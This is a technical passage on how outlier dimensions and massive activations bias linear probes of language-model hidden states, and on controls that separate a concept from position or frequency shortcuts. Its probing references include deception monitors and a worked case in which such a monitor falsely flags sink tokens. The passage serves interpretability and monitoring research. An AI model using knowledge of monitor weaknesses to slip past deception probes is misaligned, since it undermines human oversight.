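A large average value gives a coordinate no advantage in a probe with a bias. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) points out that fitting a bias is equivalent to subtracting each coordinate's mean beforehand. A coordinate that is 2,000 at every token becomes 0, so the probe can't use it. In a probe without a bias, the same coordinate can act as the bias, as probably happened in Luo and colleagues' position probe. The closed-form formula that Li and Subramani used has no bias either, so a large constant coordinate could have the same effect there unless the data are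 centred. From here on, the coordinates are centred and only their variance matters.

### The ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. If the coordinates are centred and uncorrelated, each weight can be found separately. For one coordinate with values $z_i$ and centred labels $y_i$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w z_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

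Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i z_i y_i}{\sum_i z_i^2 + \lambda}$$

The sum of the squared values is $n s^2$, where $s$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. With λ = 0 the formula gives the OLS weight, so the penalty multiplies that weight by

$$\frac{n s^2}{n s^2 + \lambda}$$

When n = λ = 1,000, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 keeps 0.9999 of its OLS weight, one with a standard deviation of 1 keeps 0.5, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps about 0.01.

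Regularisation can turn a good probe into one that relies mostly on a confound. Suppose a concept coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while an outlier dimension, uncorrelated with the first, has a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.3 with the label. Without a penalty, the probe's output correlates with the label at 0.85. With n = λ, the penalty removes 99% of the concept coordinate's weight and almost none of the outlier dimension's, and the output's correlation with the label falls to 0.32. If both coordinates had a standard deviation of 1, the penalty would halve both weights and the correlation would stay at 0.85.

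Real coordinates are correlated, but the formula still holds along the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. If one outlier dimension varies far more than the other coordinates, the first principal component nearly coincides with it.

Emneby and colleagues applied the formula to principal components in a study of Llama-2-7B. They trained probes on 8,000 prompts to predict a person's birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name. The first component had a variance of 25,570 (a standard deviation of about 160). At their preferred penalty of λ = 10,000, this component keeps 99.995% of its OLS weight, while a component with a variance of 1 keeps 44%.

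Their ridge probe nevertheless gave the first component little weight. The penalty only scales the component's OLS weight, which is near zero if the component barely correlates with birth year.

Emneby and colleagues do not say what this component is. It could be a massive activation, but only arithmetic supports this explanation. LLaMA2-7B has a massive activation at the first full stop, so a name ending in "Jr." would have one at its last token. If its value is around 2,557, about 31 such names among the 8,000 would produce a variance of 25,570.

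### Why probes need a penalty anyway

Leaving out the penalty would remove the advantage of outlier dimensions, but it causes a different problem. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the label has a small chance covariance with it. OLS divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so the resulting weight has a typical size of

$$\frac{\sigma_y}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the label. The smaller the direction's variance, the larger the weight that chance gives it.

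In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The OLS probe put much of its weight on these components. Its squared error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on new names. The ridge probe's squared error was 0.27 on the training data and 0.28 on new names.

Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the model used the directions that the probes found. They replaced a person's value along a probe's direction with another person's value and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. The squared error was 13.7 with the OLS direction, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 with the ridge direction. They chose λ by this test, and the error rose again when λ was too large.

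A penalty is useful because it suppresses directions with little variance. It has little effect on an outlier dimension, which has high variance, so strengthening the penalty to reduce overfitting also increases that dimension's relative influence.

### L1 penalties and sparse probes

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares. It sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes it popular for sparse probes, where the aim is to find a few coordinates that carry a concept. For centred, uncorrelated coordinates and a label with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is zero unless the coordinate's correlation $r$ with the label satisfies

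$$|r| > \frac{\lambda}{2ns}$$

With n = 1,000 and λ = 100, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a correlation with the label above 0.5 to be selected, while one with a standard deviation of 100 needs only 0.0005. Chance correlations in a sample of 1,000 are typically around 0.03, so the probe would select the second coordinate about 99% of the time even if it had no connection with the label. A sparse probe on raw hidden states can therefore select an outlier dimension as a "concept coordinate" just because of its large scale.

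Some ways of selecting coordinates don't depend on scale. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla keeps only each coordinate's sign. For 175 categories such as animals, he measured how well each coordinate's sign separated the category's words from the rest of the vocabulary, then scored each word by how many of the selected signs agreed. The mean AUROC was 0.981 in Qwen 3.5-4B, compared with 0.9997 for logistic regression.

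However, discarding size loses useful information. When Nalagatla replaced all magnitudes in the final hidden state with 1, the original top prediction stayed in the top five for only 60% to 93% of prompts, depending on the model. A coordinate that is almost always positive also contributes nothing to a comparison of signs. For a search without category labels, he first subtracted each coordinate's mean so that strongly biased coordinates would not dominate the comparison.

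### Stopping early

Gradient descent starts with small weights and improves them step by step. If it starts at zero and minimises half the mean squared error with step size η, a coordinate's weight after $t$ steps is

$$w_t = w_{\mathrm{OLS}}\left[1-(1-\eta s^2)^t\right]$$

The fit learns the weights of high-variance coordinates first. These coordinates also limit the step size η, because the fit diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance. If the largest standard deviation is 100, the limit is 0.0002. With η = 0.0001, the fit learns that coordinate's weight in a single step, while a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 needs about 6,900 steps to reach half its final weight, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs about 690,000.

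Stopping early therefore acts much like a ridge penalty, even when λ is zero. The table compares the methods for n = 1,000, with λ = 1,000 for ridge and λ = 100 for L1.

| Standard deviation | Share of OLS weight kept by ridge | Share learned after 10,000 steps | Correlation needed under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The Adam optimiser reduces this imbalance by dividing each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, so at first all weights change by about the same amount per step. A coordinate with 100 times the standard deviation still moves the output 100 times as much, compared with 10,000 times as much under plain gradient descent.

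### Difference-in-means probes

A difference-in-means probe needs no optimiser. Its weights are the mean hidden state of one class minus that of the other:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The deception study *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this version under the name "mass-mean probe". Each weight is proportional to the coordinate's covariance with the label, and ridge regression approaches the same direction as λ goes to infinity. The method is therefore the extreme case of ridge regression's bias towards high-variance coordinates.

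Suppose 16 uncorrelated coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and class means that differ by 0.5. An outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and class means that differ by 10, a tenth of its standard deviation. The probe gives the outlier dimension a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 0.5. If all values are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is 0.53, barely better than guessing. Without the outlier dimension, it would be 0.92.

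In this example, the outlier dimension hurts the probe because it is a poor predictor. If it followed a confound that closely matched the label, the same large weight would make the probe accurate, but because of the confound. The dimension can get a large weight even if it is unrelated to the label. With 500 examples per class, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 6 between its class means, which is 12 times the real difference in each of the other coordinates.

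A covariance correction solves the scale problem by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This raises the AUROC in the example to 0.92 and makes the probe independent of units. But a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With too few examples the matrix has no inverse, and with barely enough, the correction amplifies noise in low-variance directions, as OLS does. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal, which brings back some dependence on scale.

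Gao and colleagues compared an uncorrected difference-in-means probe with a tuned logistic probe on six data sets and six models. The logistic probe was more accurate by 7.15 percentage points averaged over layers and by 3.96 points at the best layer. Outlier dimensions might explain part of the gap, but the two probes differ in other ways.

The difference-in-means directions were more stable on average when the researchers repeatedly dropped 20% of the training data. But a stable direction doesn't necessarily represent the concept. The direction in the example above would also change little, because it points almost entirely along the outlier dimension.

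### Standardisation and massive activations

Standardisation gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. The ridge penalty then multiplies every weight by the same factor, n/(n + λ), if the coordinates are uncorrelated. In the original units, this amounts to replacing the usual penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_j s_j^2 w_j^2$$

so that a weight on a high-variance coordinate costs more. The researcher can convert the fitted probe back by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. An outlier dimension may then have a much smaller weight than the others and still contribute just as much to the output.

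Standardisation works well for persistent outliers, whose values vary across most tokens. It works poorly for massive activations, because a few extreme values determine the standard deviation. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 in some coordinate, as if each text had 100 tokens and its first one carried a massive activation. The other tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 10, and the overall standard deviation is

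$$\sqrt{0.99 \times 1^2 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2} \approx 99.5$$

After standardisation, the sink tokens have a value of about 9.95, and the ordinary tokens vary by only about 0.01. The coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, but nearly all of that variation comes from the difference between sink tokens and the rest. If the ordinary variation carried information about a concept, the probe would need a weight of about 100 to use it at its original strength. Any regulariser would penalise such a weight heavily, and the weight would add about 995 to the score of every sink token.

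The opposite problem occurs if the training data contain no sink tokens but the researcher later applies the probe to every token. The coordinate's standard deviation in training is then 1, so a sink token gets a standardised value of 1,000. A weight of 0.01, too small to matter for ordinary tokens, adds 10 to the sink token's score. If a logistic probe would otherwise give a probability of 50%, this raises it to 99.995%. A monitor for deception could therefore flag the first token of every text. Both cases follow from arithmetic, and none of the studies discussed here tested them.

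### Other ways to rescale the data

The simplest alternative is to drop the sink tokens before standardising, which preserves the full variation among ordinary tokens. The probe is then unreliable on the dropped tokens, so the researcher must apply the same filter whenever the probe is used. Filtering by magnitude is safer than filtering by position because massive activations occur at different positions in different models.

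Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles. A few extreme values hardly affect either number, so ordinary tokens keep their variation. But the extreme values remain large, around 730 in the example, and least squares is very sensitive to such points. Clipping all values to a fixed range, say −5 to 5, limits the influence of extreme values but erases differences between them.

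Per-token normalisation divides each hidden state by its own root mean square, as RMSNorm does before applying its gains. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, and all except the massive activation have a standard deviation of 1. At a sink token where the massive activation is 1,000, the divisor is about 15.7. Dividing by it shrinks the massive activation to 64, but also shrinks the token's other coordinates to about 6% of their size. If the researcher then standardises the data, the ordinary tokens vary by about 0.16 in the affected coordinate, 15 times as much as with standardisation alone.

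Per-token normalisation can also spread a confound from one coordinate to the others. If a persistent outlier dominates every hidden state and is twice as large at early tokens as at late ones, dividing by the root mean square makes all other coordinates about half as large at early tokens. Their scale then depends on token position, whereas before only the outlier's did.

The table shows what each method does to the affected coordinate in the example.

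| Treatment | Standard deviation of ordinary tokens | Value at sink tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Standardisation | 0.01 | 9.95 |
| Dropping sink tokens, then standardisation | 1 | Dropped |
| Robust scaling | 0.73 | About 730 |
| Robust scaling, then clipping at ±5 | 0.73 | 5 |
| Per-token normalisation | 1 | 64 |
| Per-token normalisation, then standardisation | 0.16 | 9.8 |

Whitening goes further than standardisation by rotating and rescaling the data so that every principal component has a standard deviation of 1 and no two coordinates correlate. This removes the advantage of every high-variance direction, including those spread over many coordinates. But it also multiplies a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, along with any noise in it.

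Full whitening also cancels the benefit of a ridge penalty. Since every component now has the same variance, the penalty multiplies all their OLS weights by the same factor, n/(n + λ), and the probe has the same direction as the OLS probe for any λ. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, that direction fitted noise and had no effect on the model's output. Whitening only the leading components avoids the worst amplification, but the researcher must then decide how many to keep.

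### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) before probing keeps only the components with the most variance, which limits how much noise a probe can fit. However, PCA chooses components without using the labels, so on raw hidden states it keeps outlier dimensions first.

Li and Subramani measured how many components were needed to explain 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer, a quantity they call linear effective dimensionality. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number changed gradually. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it collapsed in the middle layers, where very few components explained even 90% or 95%, and rose again in the last layers. The collapse coincided with outlier dimensions.

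A single coordinate can cause such a collapse. If 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one more has a standard deviation of 192, that one accounts for 90% of the total variance. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 90% or 95% of the variance. With the 90% threshold, this rule would keep only one component here.

The other components can still hold useful information. Li and Subramani found that probes for grammatical form remained accurate in the collapsed layers, so a small share of the variance was probably enough to encode it. They also tried to change the form a probe predicted by adding the difference between two classes' mean hidden states. This steering worked less well in the collapsed layers.

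Keeping a fixed, fairly large number of components is safer than using a variance threshold, and standardising first prevents one persistent outlier from dominating the leading component. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did both in *Grounding Probes*. They trained probes on a language model's hidden states to detect whether an answer contained claims its source documents didn't support. The next table gives the AUROC on new answers, with and without a reduction to 512 components, at the default penalty.

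| Model | All coordinates | 512 components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.786 | 0.888 |

When Rathmayr and colleagues instead chose the penalty by cross-validation on the training data, probes on all coordinates reached 0.886 to 0.900. PCA had therefore helped mainly by preventing overfitting, and the cross-validated penalty did this slightly better.

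### What recent papers do

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*) write that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. They standardised their activations because the variances of individual coordinates differed substantially between layers, which could make some layers harder to fit than others. They note that standardising doesn't change whether the classes are linearly separable.

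Standardisation followed by logistic regression with a squared penalty is now common in safety research. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used it to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) used it to detect misaligned reasoning in models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Gao and colleagues explain that they standardised because they didn't want a few high-variance coordinates to dominate the choice of penalty.

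Natarajan et al. and Rathmayr et al. also averaged hidden states over only the response tokens, which excluded the first token of the prompt. This probably kept the most common massive activations out of their data, though they gave other reasons for choosing those tokens.

Papers often report penalty strength as C, which is 1/λ in the scikit-learn library, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Because the loss is a sum over examples, the penalty at a given C has less effect in a larger data set. The ridge factor holds approximately for logistic regression if $n s^2$ is multiplied by at most 1/4. With 1,000 examples and the default C = 1, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 keeps up to 99.6% of its weight, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps up to 71%. Unequal scales therefore do limited harm at the default setting, but much more when the penalty is strong enough to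 control overfitting.

Several papers measured how much regularisation strength matters. Gao and colleagues' untuned baseline was equivalent to C = 1. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tried C = 1/n on 64,000 examples with 11 classes, which corresponds to n = λ in the worked example. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied C by a factor of 10,000 for a hallucination probe.

| Work | Comparison | Result |
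|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Penalty tuned for each probe instead of C = 1 | 3.52 percentage points more accurate, averaged over layers |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Tuned penalty instead of C = 1, all coordinates | AUROC of 0.886–0.900 instead of 0.786–0.851 |
| *Refit the Probe* | C = 1/n instead of a weaker penalty | Accuracy in one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418 |
| *Detection Without Correction* | C from 0.001 to 10 | AUROC varied by at most 0.8% |
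| Emneby and colleagues | λ = 10,000 instead of no penalty | Squared error on new names of 0.28 instead of 0.38 |

*Detection Without Correction* concludes from its result that the hallucination direction is a robust linear feature. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument for deception. Its probe, with C chosen by cross-validation, performed about as well as an unpenalised probe on 20 or more principal components.

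But a probe that relied on an outlier dimension would also be insensitive to C. With 1,000 examples and a standard deviation of 100, the outlier dimension keeps about 99.9% of its weight even at C = 0.001, as long as the probe isn't extremely confident. The probe could therefore still be relying on an outlier dimension when its accuracy is stable across values of C, even though that stability rules out a lucky choice of penalty.

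The comparisons in the table all vary the penalty but not the scaling. A direct test would fit the same probe to raw and standardised hidden states at several penalties, using a label that correlates with position or token frequency, and record how much the outlier dimensions contribute in each case.

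## Controls that separate the concept from the shortcut

Standardisation and a well-chosen penalty keep a probe from favouring a coordinate just because of its scale. But the probe will still use token position or frequency if they predict the label. To find out what a score depends on, a researcher has to change the labels, the data or the coordinates and check whether the score changes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

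The best-known control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addresses a different worry, that a probe's high score may reflect only its ability to learn a task rather than what the hidden state encodes. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags for each word, in roughly the proportions of the real data, so "ran" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

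*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* compares probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so much of its accuracy could have come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points.

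The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity helps probes more on the first layer.

The control task does not detect a position shortcut. A token's position is unrelated to the random label of its word, so a probe that uses only position does no better on the control task than guessing the most common label. The position-only probe for grammatical subjects described earlier has an accuracy of 87.5%. With random labels in the same proportions, it would get about 72.5%, so its selectivity is 15 points even though it uses no grammar. A frequency shortcut also goes mostly undetected, because frequency identifies only a handful of very common words. High selectivity therefore only makes memorisation a less likely explanation, although the survey *Understanding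 AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the hidden state genuinely encodes the property.

The method has critics even as a test of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that the hidden states themselves may help with random labels, in which case the control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

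Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to position. Besides the shuffled-label control described earlier, they tested how well a probe can recover position by training one on random labels that were identical for all states at the same position in a solution. Its AUROC was 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so position was only weakly readable. The shuffled-label control is the better measure of the shortcut, and the real probes beat it on all 25 tasks in both models. However, each control probe used the penalty chosen for the real probe, and tuning the penalty for the control might have raised its score a little.

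### Baselines, matched data and held-out positions

A confound-only baseline predicts the label from position, text length and log frequency, without the hidden state. The logarithm keeps a few words like "the" from dominating the fit. The baseline should also have separate terms for the first token and for several ranges of positions, because an outlier dimension's value can change in steps. A baseline limited to straight-line relationships could miss most of what the probe can exploit.

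In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Length therefore achieves about two fifths of the probe's improvement over chance. The probe clearly uses other information too, but the comparison doesn't identify it. It could be the task's difficulty, its topic, or another confound missing from the baseline.

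Matching removes the relationship between label and confound from the data. For each positive example, the researcher picks a negative one at the same position, in a text of similar length and with a word of similar frequency. A baseline that uses only the confounds then does no better than chance, so any remaining accuracy must come from something other than those confounds. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* studied how many propositions a sentence contains and matched sentences exactly for length. CPIDR, an established psycholinguistic measure, had apparently succeeded on unmatched sentences because of their length. On pairs of equally long sentences, it scored 0.416, below the chance level of 0.5.

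If a researcher trains a probe on ordinary data and tests it on data matched on the confound, a drop in accuracy indicates how much that probe relies on the confound. In matched training data, the confound doesn't predict the label, so the accuracy of a probe trained on such data indicates whether the hidden state holds anything else that does.

Matching can discard much of the data. In the subject example, keeping equal numbers of both labels at every position leaves only a quarter of the tokens. The late subjects that remain are also unusual, and many probably come from subordinate clauses. Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid this loss by randomising positions from the start, as *Shifting Mechanisms* did.

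Another control is to train the probe on some token positions and test it on others. If an outlier dimension is nearly constant within the training positions, the probe can't learn to use it to tell early tokens from late ones. A probe that still separates the labels at new positions has probably learned something other than position. A failure is harder to interpret, because the outlier dimension may take values at the new positions that never occurred in training, as when a probe trained without sink tokens is tested on one. The model might also represent the concept differently at the start of a text, when it has little context.

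*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested its spelling probes on words that were not in the training data, which rules out memorising individual words. A probe that relied on word frequency would still pass this test, since both sets can contain common and rare words. To test for this shortcut, one could train the probe on common words and test it on rare ones.

### Probes with and without the outlier dimensions

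These controls show whether position or frequency could explain a score, but not whether outlier dimensions are involved. To test that, a researcher can train one probe on the outlier dimensions alone, one on all other coordinates, and many on random sets of coordinates the same size as the outlier set. The researcher should choose the outlier dimensions on the training data and standardise all coordinates so that differences in scale don't determine the result. If a probe on two outlier dimensions reaches 85% accuracy while probes on a hundred random pairs stay near the majority-class rate, the outlier dimensions are unusually good predictors of the label.

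If the probe on the other coordinates is as accurate as the original, this suggests that the original didn't need the outlier dimensions. But it may not have needed them because the other coordinates also encode position, in which case the shortcut remains. Luo and colleagues found that sentiment scores barely changed when they set the outliers to zero, but they did not report whether they could still predict position, so their results leave this possibility open. Training a position probe on the remaining coordinates would test it directly. If that probe succeeds, unchanged accuracy on the concept is no evidence against a position shortcut.

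A fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because an outlier dimension can hold information about the task itself. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight language models on five tasks with two classes each, such as judging the sentiment of a review or whether two questions mean the same. They then picked the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each sentence by whether its value lay above or below a threshold:

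$$\text{label} = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad x_\rho > \mu_\rho + \epsilon$$

Here $x_\rho$ is the value of that coordinate, $\mu_\rho$ is its mean, and $\epsilon$ is the shift that worked best on the training data. If the opposite direction worked better, they reversed the inequality.

In GPT-2, the single coordinate with the highest variance was enough for an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole fine-tuned model. In BERT the gap was much larger, 69.4% compared with 83.6%. But the coordinate with the highest variance wasn't always the most useful one. BERT reached 82.2% with the best single coordinate for each task, which was usually among those with the highest variance.

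Rudman and colleagues studied fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states so that they separate the classes, and in GPT-2 it also raised the variance of the largest outlier dimension from about 619 to about 3,512. Their result therefore shows that an outlier dimension can encode the label after fine-tuning, but not that one does so in models without fine-tuning, which most probing studies examine.

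Removing an outlier dimension can also hurt a probe that uses it to correct for position. Suppose a coordinate equals the concept plus the position, each coded as +1 or −1, and an outlier dimension equals 20 times the position. In matched data, a probe can subtract a twentieth of the outlier dimension from the first coordinate and recover the concept perfectly. Without the outlier dimension, the first coordinate is 0 for half the tokens, so accuracy falls to 75%. A probe on the outlier dimension alone gets 50%, which is chance.

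For the same reason, a large weight on an outlier dimension doesn't prove that the probe exploits it. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the covariances between each coordinate and the probe's output. The weights and covariances had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The covariances pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the class means, so many of the weights may serve to cancel noise.

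### Erasing position or frequency

A researcher can remove whatever predicts the confound from the whole hidden state instead of deleting individual coordinates. *Code Correctness* used linear regression to predict each coordinate from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on the rest.

Regressing out token position works poorly for a massive activation if the regression uses the position number as a linear term. Suppose a coordinate has the same large value at the first token of every 20-token sequence and is 0 at the other tokens. A straight line through positions 1 to 20 explains only 14% of its variance, so 86% remains and a probe can still identify the first token. Subtracting the coordinate's mean at each position would remove all of the variance.

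*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more general method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a hidden state $x$ with mean $\mu$, it computes

$$r(x) = x - A^{+}PA\,(x-\mu)$$

The matrix $A$ whitens the data. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with the property to erase, and $A^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result removes the property and otherwise changes the hidden states as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. Researchers can apply LEACE to a new token without knowing its position, which the regression method requires.

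The paper proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the mean hidden state is the same for every class. Making the means equal requires erasing only one direction when the classes are early and late tokens, and at most 19 directions when they are 20 separate positions.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it also does not cover linear predictors scored by AUROC, which measures ranking and is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 at early tokens, while at late tokens it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. But a random late token has a higher value than a random early one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75. Massive activations could easily produce such cases, because a few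 extreme values can offset many ordinary ones in the mean.

### One invented probe under every control

The subject example shows how the controls behave when the right answer is known. Suppose an outlier dimension has one value at positions 1 to 5 and another at positions 6 to 20. A separate concept coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 at subject tokens and −1 at all others. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an unpenalised logistic probe on three hidden states. The first contains only position, the second contains only the concept because its outlier dimension is constant, and the third contains both. Before matching, always answering "no" is correct for 72.5% of tokens. In the matched data, half the tokens at every position belong to the subject.

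| Control | Position only | Concept only | Both | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 86.7 | 91.9 | High accuracy doesn't identify the source |
| Random label for each word | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | No memorisation, but a shortcut is possible |
| Outlier dimension alone | 87.5 | 72.5 | 87.5 | Above 72.5, it predicts the label |
| All other coordinates | 72.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | Above 72.5, other coordinates also predict it |
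| All other coordinates, if one of them also stores position | 87.5 | 86.7 | 91.9 | No change doesn't rule out a shortcut |
| Ordinary training data, matched test data | 50.0 | 81.4 | 73.8 | At 50, the probe uses only position |
| Matched training and test data | 50.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | Above 50, there is more than position |
| Training on positions 6–20, test on 1–5 | 20.0 | 56.5 | 56.5 | Low accuracy may reflect different label rates |
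| Position erased, LEACE fitted on ordinary data | 72.5 | 72.5 | 76.9 | A fall doesn't prove a shortcut |
| Position erased, LEACE fitted on matched data | 72.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | Above 72.5, there is more than position |

A position-only baseline scores 87.5% here, slightly more than the probe that uses only the concept. A probe can therefore fail to beat a confound-only baseline without relying on the confound. A fairer test adds position to the concept probe's score, which raises accuracy to 91.9%. The gain over 87.5% must come from the concept.

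When information about both position and the concept is available, the ordinary probe scores only 73.8% on matched data, but a retrained probe scores 84.1%. The original probe relied on position even though it could have used the concept.

The probe separates subjects from other tokens well at the held-out early positions, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its accuracy there is poor compared with the 80% that always answering "yes" would achieve. This is because the probe learned its threshold where subjects are rare, so it answers "no" too often where they are common. A test on held-out positions should therefore use AUROC or equal numbers of both labels.

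In ordinary data, subject tokens tend to come early, so the concept coordinate covaries with position, and erasing position with LEACE also alters that coordinate. If the hidden state contains no other trace of position, LEACE deletes the concept coordinate. If position is also present elsewhere, LEACE subtracts the average value for early or late tokens from the concept coordinate, which makes typical subjects and non-subjects harder to tell apart. In either case, accuracy falls even though the hidden state represented the concept. Fitting LEACE on matched data, where the concept and position do not covary, avoids the problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related distinction between erasing an attribute globally and erasing it within each class of the task.

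### Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can pass all of these controls and still find information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no new probe was more than about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

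The table shows their results for ordinary, unmasked input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
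| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information didn't make word prediction worse, so the last layer apparently doesn't use it for that task. The part-of-speech results are much more convincing than those for grammatical relations, because the procedure removed 738 of 768 directions for grammatical relations, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

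Elazar and colleagues recognised that removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it, and gave word position and syntactic function as an example. They therefore added the correct label back to the cleaned hidden state as a separate vector and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered to 92.7% for the 45 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably removed other useful information.

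Outlier dimensions complicate this test in two ways, though both points are inferences. First, the projection sets the removed component to zero. LLaMA2-7B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero but not when they are set to their average values, so removing a direction that overlaps with one could damage the model even if the model doesn't use the concept. LEACE avoids this problem because it moves the erased component to its mean. Second, removing a random direction is too mild a comparison, because in a model with 4,096 coordinates, that direction's component along any one outlier dimension is typically about 1.6% of its length. A better control would match the probe's direction along the outlier dimensions and be random elsewhere.

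Suppose the subject probe's direction passes this stricter test because erasing it lowers the model's next-word accuracy from 40% to 35%, while erasing the comparison direction lowers it only to 39.8%. The model evidently uses the subject probe's direction, but if the researcher trained the probe on ordinary data, the model may be using the position information in that direction. Training the probe on matched data before erasing its direction makes that explanation much less likely.

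## How a large coordinate changes a logit-lens reading

Unlike a trained probe, the logit lens has no weights of its own that could be adjusted to reduce the effect of an outlier dimension. A large coordinate increases the divisor that scales the whole hidden state and adds its own term to every token's logit.

### One hidden state, step by step

The earlier example of per-token normalisation used a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of typical size 1, except for one at 1,000. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square $s$, which is about 15.7 here and would be 1 without the outlier. We assume for now that all the learned gains equal 1.

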